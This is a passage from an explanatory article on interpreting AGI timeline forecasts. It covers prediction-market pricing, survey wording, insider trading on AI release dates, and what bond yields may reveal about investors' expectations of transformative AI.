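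A forecast by one person avoids this problem. One Samotsvety member gave AGI a 39% chance by 2030 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2034. Since 39% is half of 78%, their median would have been 2030 if the group had used LEAP's conditional wording. The member gave no date for a 90% chance because their probability never got that high.

Other forecasts are conditional on what people do. The AI Futures forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumed no deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 50% chance on that assumption, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027, their unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

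Manifold's 2038 also differs from the other dates because it's a mean. The site multiplies each year by its probability and adds the results. One trader noticed that the headline date was 2031 even though the probabilities for the years through 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. The scale ends around 2050, and traders treat its last year as covering everything later, so a mean of 2038 is compatible with a median almost anywhere on the scale. An undated copy of the page on Manifold shows 2046. The Information described 2036 as the even-odds date for Manifold's traders, but if that year came from a headline like this one, the median could have been much earlier.

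Forecasts can differ even when the criteria are identical. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's general question, but its headline date in April 2026 was 2036, while Metaculus's median in February was April 2033. Manifold's headline is a mean, which is usually later than a median when a few people expect a very late date, and this could explain much of the three-year gap. Only 23 people had traded on Manifold, so the rest of the gap may not mean much.

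### Every task or every occupation?

People can give very different dates for what looks like the same event. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116.

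If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Instead it was 69 years later, and in the previous year's survey the gap was over a century (2060 for tasks, 2164 for occupations). The size of the gap surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that participants asked about occupations had to give dates for particular jobs first, such as surgeon, which may have made them think of practical obstacles. Some people also think an occupation involves more than a list of tasks.

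Anyone who cites 2047 as what AI researchers believe is therefore citing their answer to only one of two wordings. A forecaster with a median of 2070 expects the event later than the researchers did under that wording, and much earlier than they did under the other. Summaries of the survey can change the event again. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI doing every task "better or more cheaply than humans". The survey required AI to be both better and cheaper, so a cheap AI that did every task badly would satisfy the summary's definition but not the survey's.

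### When a percentage is not a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would say then that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute that runs LEAP announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

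Critics pointed out that panelists had to pick the closest of three scenarios, even if none fitted well. The slow scenario had AI doing about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and panelists could not choose less progress than that. The institute agreed to say "best matching" when it reported the results.

A more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of unmistakably rapid progress. They expect 90% of panelists to choose that scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it if progress is slower. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. Another forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 35%, but expects only 60% of panelists to recognise it, and 3% to choose it otherwise. The expected share is again about 23%, although the second forecaster thinks rapid progress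 is more than three times as likely. The expected share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when panelists are sure to be unanimous.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors still defended asking about a future vote, because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question otherwise too vague to score.

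LEAP's AGI question also depends on panelists' opinions, but it asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree. However, the institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so there may be no panel left to vote in 2050.

### Checking whether two questions match

A forecaster can check for a mismatch by naming an outcome that would resolve one question "yes" and the other "no", and estimating its probability. This needs doing in both directions. If A is the event the forecaster has in mind and B is the event in the contract, then

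P(B) = P(A) − P(A without B) + P(B without A).

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI, as LEAP defines it, a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, while Kalshi's any-company contract is at 64%. The forecaster also thinks there is a 45% chance that a company announces AGI by then without having built anything that meets LEAP's standard, perhaps because the label helps sell a product, and a 3% chance that an AI meets the standard but no company announces it. Their probability for the contract is then 20% − 3% + 45%, or 62%. They almost agree with the market, even though their forecast for LEAP's AGI is 44 points below the contract price.

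If the forecaster instead puts the chance of a premature announcement at 15%, their probability for the contract is 32%, and they do disagree with the market. But the disagreement may be about how companies advertise. Before changing their AGI forecast, they should ask whether traders know something about AI or only expect companies to use the term "AGI" more loosely.

One Manifold user has turned this check into a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which resolves "yes" if the system that settles Metaculus's general question isn't one the user would call AGI. It stood at 76%, with only seven traders. If that figure also holds for systems that arrive by November 2030, Metaculus's 50% chance by that date includes only a 12% chance (24% of 50%) of something the user would call AGI. The total chance of AGI by the user's definition could still be much higher, because the user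 might count an AI that can't assemble a model car, which Metaculus's question requires.

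## What does the price in a thin market tell you?

Even when a contract matches the event a forecaster has in mind, its price can differ a lot from what informed people believe. This is most likely in a thin market, where few people trade and a small amount of money can move the price. Correcting a wrong price there may earn too little to be worth anyone's time.

### How a trade moves the price

Kalshi and Polymarket each run an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The trader whose offer is waiting is called the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. Suppose the order book for "Yes" on an AGI contract looks like this:

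| Waiting offers | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| To sell | 25 cents | 1,000 |
| To sell | 20 cents | 300 |
| To sell | 16 cents | 200 |
| To buy | 12 cents | 250 |
| To buy | 9 cents | 500 |

The midpoint between the best buy and sell offers is 14 cents. Someone who wants 400 contracts immediately buys 200 at 16 cents and 200 at 20 cents, for $72. The midpoint is now 16 cents and the last trade was at 20, so a $72 purchase has made the event look more likely. The market makers will offer more contracts at 16 cents, and the price will fall back, unless they suspect that the buyer knew something.

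Economists call an automated trader like Manifold's an automated market maker. The best-known pricing formula for one is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Moving the price from p up to q by buying "Yes" costs

b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)),

where b is a number that the venue chooses. With b = 100, going from 30% to 40% costs 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6), or about 15 units of money. With b = 10,000 it costs about 1,540.

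The number of contracts the buyer receives is b times the rise in the log odds, or 44.2 when b is 100. If the event happens, they gain 28.8 units, and if it doesn't, they lose the 15.4 they paid. Both results equal b times the change in the market's log score, so the rule pays people for improving the forecast.

Correcting the price may not pay traders much. If the true probability is 40%, the expected profit from moving the price there is 0.4 × 28.8 − 0.6 × 15.4, or about 2.3 units. In dollars, correcting a ten-point error would earn $2.26 on average with b = 100, which is too little to justify a week of studying AI progress, and $226 with b = 10,000.

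Manifold uses a slightly different formula, but we can still compare its market depth with that of a market using Hanson's rule. The 500-unit bet moved Manifold's question about OpenAI claiming AGI from 23% to 15%. It would have had the same effect under Hanson's rule if b were about 1,170.

### Money that is locked up for years

Money in a contract can't earn a return elsewhere until the contract pays out or the trader sells it. If the trader could earn a yearly return r elsewhere, a dollar paid in T years is worth d = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T today. A trader who believes the event has probability p therefore values "Yes" at d × p and "No" at d × (1 − p).

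For a five-year contract and a 5% return, d is 0.784. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the event has a 10% chance values "Yes" at about 8 cents and "No" at about 71 cents. Buying "No" at 71 cents amounts to selling "Yes" at 29, so this trader does nothing while "Yes" trades between 8 and 29 cents. They may think a price of 25 cents is absurd, but they expect to make more by investing their money elsewhere at 5% than by betting against it.

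This band is 1 − d wide, whatever the trader believes. Interest on open positions narrows it. If the venue pays 4% and the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, locking up money costs only about 1% a year.

| Time until the contract pays | Width with no interest | Width if the venue pays 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 year | 4.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 years | 21.6 points | 4.9 points |
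| 10 years | 38.6 points | 9.5 points |

In the five-year example, interest would narrow the band to between about 9.5 and 14 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, at about 4% a year. Polymarket has paid a similar rate, but only on selected long-dated markets. Both can change their terms, so a forecaster should look up the current rate for the contract.

The band's position depends on the trader's belief. If a trader thinks an event has a 10% chance, the band extends from 2 points below that to about 20 points above. At 50%, it extends equally in both directions. Having to lock up money therefore discourages traders from correcting prices that are too high for unlikely events or too low for likely ones.

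The same calculation can turn a price into the range of beliefs compatible with it. In January 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 stood at 40% and had four years to run. If the money staked earned no interest, anyone who put the probability between 27% and 49% would have had no reason to trade at that price. With 4% interest, the range shrinks to between 38% and 42%. A forecaster at 30% therefore disagrees with the market if the stake earns that interest, but may not if it earns none.

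These bands are somewhat too wide in practice. An AGI contract pays "Yes" as soon as the company makes the announcement, which could be years before the deadline. Traders can also sell early if the price moves their way, although in a thin market they may not find a buyer.

### Are distant prices too close to 50%?

If locked-up money matters, prices should be least accurate when a contract is far from expiry. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in 2013. Prices close to expiry were fairly well calibrated, while earlier prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites their result as evidence that calibration depends on both the price and the time left.

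*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures the same effect on Kalshi. It fits

log odds of the event = a + s × log odds of the price,

where a slope s above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. If a is zero, a slope of 1.32 turns a price of 20% into a probability of 14%.

A forecaster shouldn't apply that correction mechanically to an AI milestone. For contracts with more than a month left, the slope ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sport, so a price of 20% would become 21% with the entertainment slope and 8% with the sport slope. The Kalshi analysis has no category for AI, and it groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have years left. About half of the variation in slopes was estimation noise.

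The largest recent study of cheap contracts is Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026). It covers 588 million trades on Polymarket up to March 2026 and calculates what each purchase would have earned if held until the contract settled. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar overall, although the 95% interval runs from a 47-cent loss to an 8-cent gain. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8 cents per dollar.

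The result for cheap contracts depends on the averaging:

| How the study averaged | Return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| By dollars spent | −19.3% |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Each event counts equally, however many contracts it has | +4.1% |
| Technology only, by dollars spent | −18.9% |
| Technology only, each contract counts equally | −20.7% |

Cheap contracts tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts, such as a list of possible winners, so the evidence of a bias is weaker for an AGI contract on a single yes-or-no question. The technology results suggest a bias, but only the last row's interval excludes zero, and the category mixes AI with other technology topics.

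If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 20% on average, the event happens about 4% of the time. A forecaster can ignore a one-point error for most purposes, but it matters more to someone who multiplies small probabilities together or compares a 1% risk with a 2% risk. The bias also affects more expensive contracts. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted each contract equally, losses were largest for purchases at around 20 to 25 cents, a range in which AGI contracts have often traded.

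Locked-up money could produce a bias of this size even on short contracts. If a contract has a 4% chance of paying out, three months to go, and no interest on collateral, its price can reach 5.2 cents before a risk-neutral trader would bet against it. In some events, Polymarket reduces the cash that sellers need by letting them share collateral across outcomes that can't all happen, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on cheap contracts were no smaller in those events. Some buyers probably like bets with a small chance of a large payout, as racegoers and lottery players do.

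### Other reasons the price may not be a probability

Fees and spreads allow larger pricing errors to go uncorrected. If the best offer is 2 cents above the midpoint and the fee is 1 cent, a trader has to think the midpoint is more than 3 points too low before buying. This is a much larger obstacle at 5% than at 50%. The 0.8% profit on likely outcomes is before fees, and money invested at 5% a year earns as much in two months, so it isn't surprising that traders haven't eliminated it. But fees can't fully explain the long-shot bias, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found losses on cheap contracts in markets without reported fees.

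A price also reflects the chance that the venue settles the contract wrongly. Suppose a trader gives an event a 10% chance. They also think there is a 10% chance that the venue rules "No" if the event happens, and a 5% chance that it rules "Yes" if the event doesn't happen. A "Yes" share that pays $1 is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5 cents. In March 2025, voters holding Polymarket's settlement coin ruled "Yes" on a contract worth about $7 million on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine, although the countries hadn't signed one. Polymarket accepted that users had expected a different ruling, but paid no refunds. Voters would have far more room to disagree about a claim to have built AGI.

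Even without any of these problems, the price needn't equal the average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this with a simple model in which every trader stakes the same amount on the side they favour. Each pair of "Yes" and "No" contracts costs $1, so when "Yes" trades at 30 cents, 30% of the money comes from people buying "Yes". This means 30% of traders believe the probability is above 30%, and the rest believe it is below. The average belief could then be anywhere from about 9%, if the first group are all just above 30% and the rest are at 0%, to about 51%, if the first group are at 100% and the rest are just below 30%. Real traders' beliefs are rarely so extreme, but opinions vary more about AGI than about most things.

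Some people may also trade to hedge against a loss. A programmer who expects AGI to end their career could buy "Yes" as insurance, even at a price above their own probability. An investor whose AI shares would rise if AGI were announced could buy "No" to insure against it not happening. Hedging can therefore push the price in either direction. It probably has little effect on today's AGI contracts, which are too small to insure many careers.

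A more unusual problem is that the money may be worth less if the event happens. If AGI makes everything cheap, or kills everyone, winning a bet on it isn't much use. Suppose a dollar is worth k times as much if the event happens as it is if it doesn't. The price at which a trader with belief p is willing to take either side is then

k × p ÷ (k × p + 1 − p).

If a trader believes the probability is 30% and k is 0.5, the price is 18%. If k is zero, the price is zero whatever the trader believes, so we can't learn the probability of human extinction from any market. Nobody has measured k for AGI. For a contract on a company's announcement, k is probably close to 1, because an announcement changes little by itself.

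### Are busier markets more accurate?

One reason not to dismiss thin markets is the record of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange with a $500 limit on stakes. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared its prices with 964 polls over five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and its advantage was clearest more than 100 days before the vote. But a poll measures how people would vote today, so it isn't really a forecast, and beating it months ahead is a fairly easy test. Traders can also learn from decades of past election results, but they have no past arrival of AGI to learn from.

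Asterisk found that higher trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample. It found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. It suggested that busy short markets may attract people who want entertainment, with experts arriving later, or that much of the money may come from a few people making large bets. AI milestones are mostly long-run questions, so volume probably matters for them. But the result is only a correlation, and popular questions may be easier to forecast.

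Asterisk also counts several big misses among markets with very low volume, Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021, which averaged only $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last full week of December. That was a week before the Omicron variant hit, and the contract settled as "Yes".

By this measure, AGI contracts aren't unusually small. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had a volume of $78,000 by June 2026, close to the $82,000 median for the markets Asterisk considers most useful, those on wars, bank failures and similar risks. But an AGI contract may take a year or more to reach that total.

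Low liquidity can also slow the market's reaction to news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared Kalshi's prices during live sports games with win probabilities calculated from public information. Prices moved in the right direction after news but not far enough, especially when liquidity was low. If AI contracts behave the same way, the price shortly after a surprising model release will understate how much traders' views have changed. An AGI contract could also stay mispriced for much longer than a sports contract, which is soon settled by the game's result.

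A single correction for the time left won't work either. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that the bias in sports contracts follows a U-shape as expiry approaches. Prices behaved like probabilities in the middle of a contract's life but not in the final minutes.

### When somebody knows

A market price can carry valuable information even if only one trader is informed, and that trader can move the price more easily in a thin market than in a deep one. The best-documented cases of suspected insider trading in AI concern release dates.

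In October 2025, a new account bet $40,000 on Polymarket that OpenAI would launch a web browser before the end of the month, and made $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business*. If the account held its contracts to the end and paid no fees, it bought them at an average of about 85 cents. Other traders already thought the launch was likely, so an insider would have added only the last 15 points to the price. According to WIRED reporting relayed in Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), 13 new accounts together staked over $309,000 in the hours before the browser's release.

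In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, has flagged 77 suspicious positions on events at OpenAI since March 2023, held in 60 accounts. The events include the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* says the firm looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of its bets. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, but didn't name the person or describe the trades.

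In the largest case involving an AI developer, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google engineer in May 2026 (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). It alleged that he bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket using the company's confidential information and made about $1.2 million. Most of the known bets behind that profit were on Google's annual list of popular searches. Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had reportedly made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. In September, the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

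Apart from the dismissal and the charges, the evidence is circumstantial. Reporters write about well-timed bets that won, so their stories can't show how often similar bets lose. A confident outsider could also place a large bet from a new account. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a score for how much information has leaked into a price, includes several OpenAI launches among its suspected episodes. It also warns that informed trading is much easier to identify afterwards than as it happens, which is when a forecaster needs to know.

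Insider knowledge may also reach the price very late. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes an account that first bet on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market was still at 17%. People had been planning the operation for some time, so a forecaster who took the low price as proof that nobody knew anything would have been wrong.

### What a sudden jump is worth

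Suspicious bets seem to carry some information. In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined bets of at least $2,500 on military events at prices of 35 cents or less. More than half of them won, whereas at most 35% would have won if the prices were fair. Going from 35% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If the same factor applied to AI releases, a forecaster who gave a launch this week a 20% chance would raise that to 32% after seeing such a bet. That is a substantial increase, but if the bet had pushed a thin market from 20% to 60%, the price would have risen more than the evidence justified.

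The collective also found that professional traders and automated accounts copy the bets of likely insiders. When ten accounts buy in the same hour, they may all be acting on one person's information or mistake. Several companies sell tools for finding trades to copy, so copying is likely to become more common.

A sudden price move is more informative when the contract concerns a decision that somebody has already made and the deadline is near. For example, an employee can know that a model will launch on Thursday. But nobody has decided the year in which AI will first outperform professionals in every occupation, so even insiders have to forecast it. They may know about unreleased results that bear on the date, but colleagues at the same company often disagree about it.

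AGI contracts that pay on an announcement fall somewhere in between. If the price of Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 jumped one evening in December, the buyer might have seen a draft press release. A forecaster should then raise their probability of the announcement, but would have much less reason to change their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### What to read besides the price

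**Depth** is the amount of money waiting in the order book near the current price. It determines how much it would cost to move the price to your own forecast. If that would cost $72, as in the example above, the market may disagree with you only because nobody has bothered to spend that much. If it would cost $50,000, and the contract pays interest, people who agree with you have left a large bet untaken. Polymarket's AGI contract had $9,139 available for trading in June 2026, but some of that may have been too far from the current price to matter for a realistic bet.

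A wide **spread** shows that market makers are uncertain or few. If the best offers are to buy at 5 cents and sell at 35, the midpoint is 20%, but traders have agreed only that the contract is worth between 5 and 35 cents. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket displays the last trade price instead of the midpoint, so the headline number can stay the same while the offers move.

The **number of traders** helps show whether a price reflects many opinions or a few large bets. The same AGI contract had 504 traders, who averaged about $155 in volume each. Most traders probably trade once and leave, and one person can use several accounts, so far fewer people's current opinions affect the price. A list of the largest holders is more informative, if the venue publishes one. If one account owns most of the "No" contracts, the price mainly reflects its owner's opinion.

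The **age of the last trade** matters most after important news. For example, an AGI contract that nobody has traded since August 2026 still displays a price from before the launch of GPT-6 Astra. If the waiting offers have moved since the last trade, they are a better guide than the last price. If they haven't, it helps to check whether the makers are still active, because an old offer may belong to someone who has forgotten about it.

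## Do stock and bond prices contain a forecast of AI timelines?

Few people trade contracts on AI milestones, but anyone who expects AI to transform the economy can also trade on that belief in far larger markets. The market for US government bonds is one of the deepest in the world, so nobody can move its prices with a few thousand dollars. If investors expected an AI boom or catastrophe in the 2030s, that expectation should already affect the prices of bonds that pay out then.

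Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, to forecast AI. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on a TIPS bond, which is the yearly return to someone who holds it until it matures, is therefore a real rate that anyone can look up.

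### Why a boom or a catastrophe would raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + δ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The last symbol, θ, is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

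With ρ = 1%, δ = 0 and θ = 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as causing growth above 30%, which would put the rate above 31%. Keeping growth at 2% and raising δ, the yearly chance of extinction, to 8% also gives 11%, so a forecaster can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

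These examples assume that investors are sure about what is coming. Suppose instead there is a probability p that money will be worthless when a bond pays out, either because everyone is dead or because everyone already has all they want. A bond that pays $1 in T years is then worth only 1 − p times as much as it would be otherwise, which raises its yearly yield by about

−ln(1 − p) ÷ T.

| Chance that money is worthless by the payout date | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
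|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Bonds could therefore carry information about extinction risk that prediction contracts can't, because a bond gets cheaper when investors expect money to become worthless.

The table's figures for a boom are upper limits, because money keeps some of its value if the boom starts shortly before the bond pays. After five years of 30% annual growth, people are 3.7 times as rich, so with θ = 1 an extra dollar is still worth 27% as much to them as before.

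### Do rates really follow growth?

In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues compared real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. The US 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and their fitted line predicts growth of 2.6% a year at that rate. They concluded that investors were firmly rejecting AI timelines of ten years or less.

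These charts contain less evidence than the number of points suggests, as the authors acknowledge. The decades overlap, so those starting in 2000 and 2001 share nine years, and the four economies tend to grow and shrink together. Their paper adds professional forecasts for 89 countries and finds that real rates are higher where and when forecasters expect faster growth. But *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found a modest or even negative link, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. None of this research could include a country whose investors expected 30% growth, so applying the results to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

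The evidence on how extinction risk would affect saving and investment comes from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People seem to invest less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has measured how that affects a whole country's interest rate.

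### Where rates are now

Real rates are much higher than when Chow and colleagues wrote. The 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 10-year TIPS sold in November 2025 yielded 1.843% (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2025), and the equivalent sale a year later yielded 2.903%, the highest since July 2002 (the German report *US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026).

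On Chow and colleagues' fitted line, a rate of 2.91% corresponds to growth of about 4% a year over the next decade. That would be very fast for a rich country, but it is far below 30%. It is doubtful that investors expect even 4%, because the rise in the rate has more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes it mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier borrowing by the government and companies. In November, traders also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its own rate in December.

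Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September was in real yields. Higher expected inflation therefore can't explain most of the rise, but many other causes could. For example, heavy borrowing by companies to build AI data centres could raise real yields without anyone expecting a boom in the 2030s.

Rates can also move a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. The US 10-year real rate rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% by December, while the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation. By the formula behind the table, a new 23% chance of extinction within ten years would cause a rise of that size.

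The level of rates is no easier to interpret. With the values used above, the formula gives a rate of 3% for ordinary growth of 2% and no AI, which is almost exactly today's rate. But in 2022 the actual rate was more than a percentage point below 3%. If the formula can be off by this much, a forecaster can't treat a one-point difference as evidence about AI.

### What bonds do when a new AI model comes out

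One way to help separate AI's effect on yields from other causes is to look only at changes around days when news about AI arrived. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 15 or 30 trading days before each release to the same number of days after it. Many of these periods overlap, so they used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases.

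Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. If AI progress makes investors expect faster growth, yields should rise. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the shorter period and 13% in the longer one. A second test, which doesn't assume that release dates are random, gave 8% and 15%.

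They then sorted the releases by how the median date moved on Metaculus's "general AI" question, which includes assembling a model car. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, and in the shorter period a result like that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Yields showed no significant change around the 13. Higher yields therefore can't simply mean that AI is expected sooner, since yields fell around the releases that led forecasters to expect it sooner.

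The result is reasonably robust for such a small sample. The 2025 working-paper version covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and yields also fell around the faster-progress releases of 2025. Dropping any three releases leaves the direction unchanged, although some combinations make the result statistically insignificant. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to 3 points, although that overstates the total because the periods overlap. Yet the 10-year real rate was slightly higher in November 2025 than at the end of 2022, so either much of the fall later reversed or something else pushed rates up by a similar amount.

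### Why would good news for AI lower yields?

In the simplest economic model, where everyone gains and loses alike, a fall in yields means investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. They find these numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

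Greater uncertainty could explain the falls in real rates. People save more when the future is less predictable, and under standard assumptions this lowers the real rate by ½θ²v, where v is the variance of growth. If AI news raised expected growth by 1 point but also raised its standard deviation from 2 points to 20, the rate would fall by about 1 point. Andrews and Farboodi's estimates suggest that uncertainty contributed little to the falls they observed, though the estimates rely on the same simple model.

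AI may also make some people rich while leaving others worse off. The economist Caleb Maresca modelled this in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero, whereas the formula above gives 12%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that if buyers of safe bonds expect to lose wages and don't own the shares that gain, they will want to save more. A related theory is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them and so push up bond prices.

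Chow and colleagues had answered an early form of this objection. They argued that investors affect prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would push rates up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), also supports the view that rates would rise. It assumes that a household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Maresca has thus derived both very high and near-zero rates from the arrival of transformative AI, depending on how he assumed its benefits would be shared.

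Some of the fall may be unrelated to expected consumption. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to pay its debts, which makes its bonds safer. If that were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should have moved around the releases, but it didn't clearly do so. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long bonds.

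*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. That would fit the theories about unequal gains if investors expect open models to spread the benefits more widely, though the result could have other causes.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the link between growth and the value of money, because growth can take different forms. If AI mainly produces new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people may want an extra dollar in 2040 as much as they do now. They would then have no reason to save less, and the prospect of a boom wouldn't raise rates. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

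### Can anyone profit from being right?

Market prices are good evidence only if people who spot a mistake can make money by correcting it. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong about AI, traders could easily make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can bet that real rates will rise, or borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money now.

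The bet pays only when other investors agree or the boom becomes visible. An investor who expects a boom in 2035 could lose money for years before then, and many fund managers would lose their clients while waiting. Prediction contracts tie up money in a similar way, but a bond trader can sell at any time in a busy market. Someone who expects extinction benefits only if other investors become frightened early enough to leave time to spend the winnings. Borrowing to spend now avoids that problem, but few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at close to the government's rate.

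The bet against long-term bonds has done well. The US 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.19% in late November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026). A bond making a single inflation-adjusted payment at the end of 2052 would have lost nearly 30% of its real value, and someone betting against it would have profited. But rates may have risen because of the war and government borrowing, so the profit is only weak evidence for that person's AI timeline.

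Rates may also be low because few investors have thought about explosive growth at all. In the podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. We can't tell from low rates alone whether investors have considered short timelines and rejected them or whether most have never considered them.

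### Why not use share prices?

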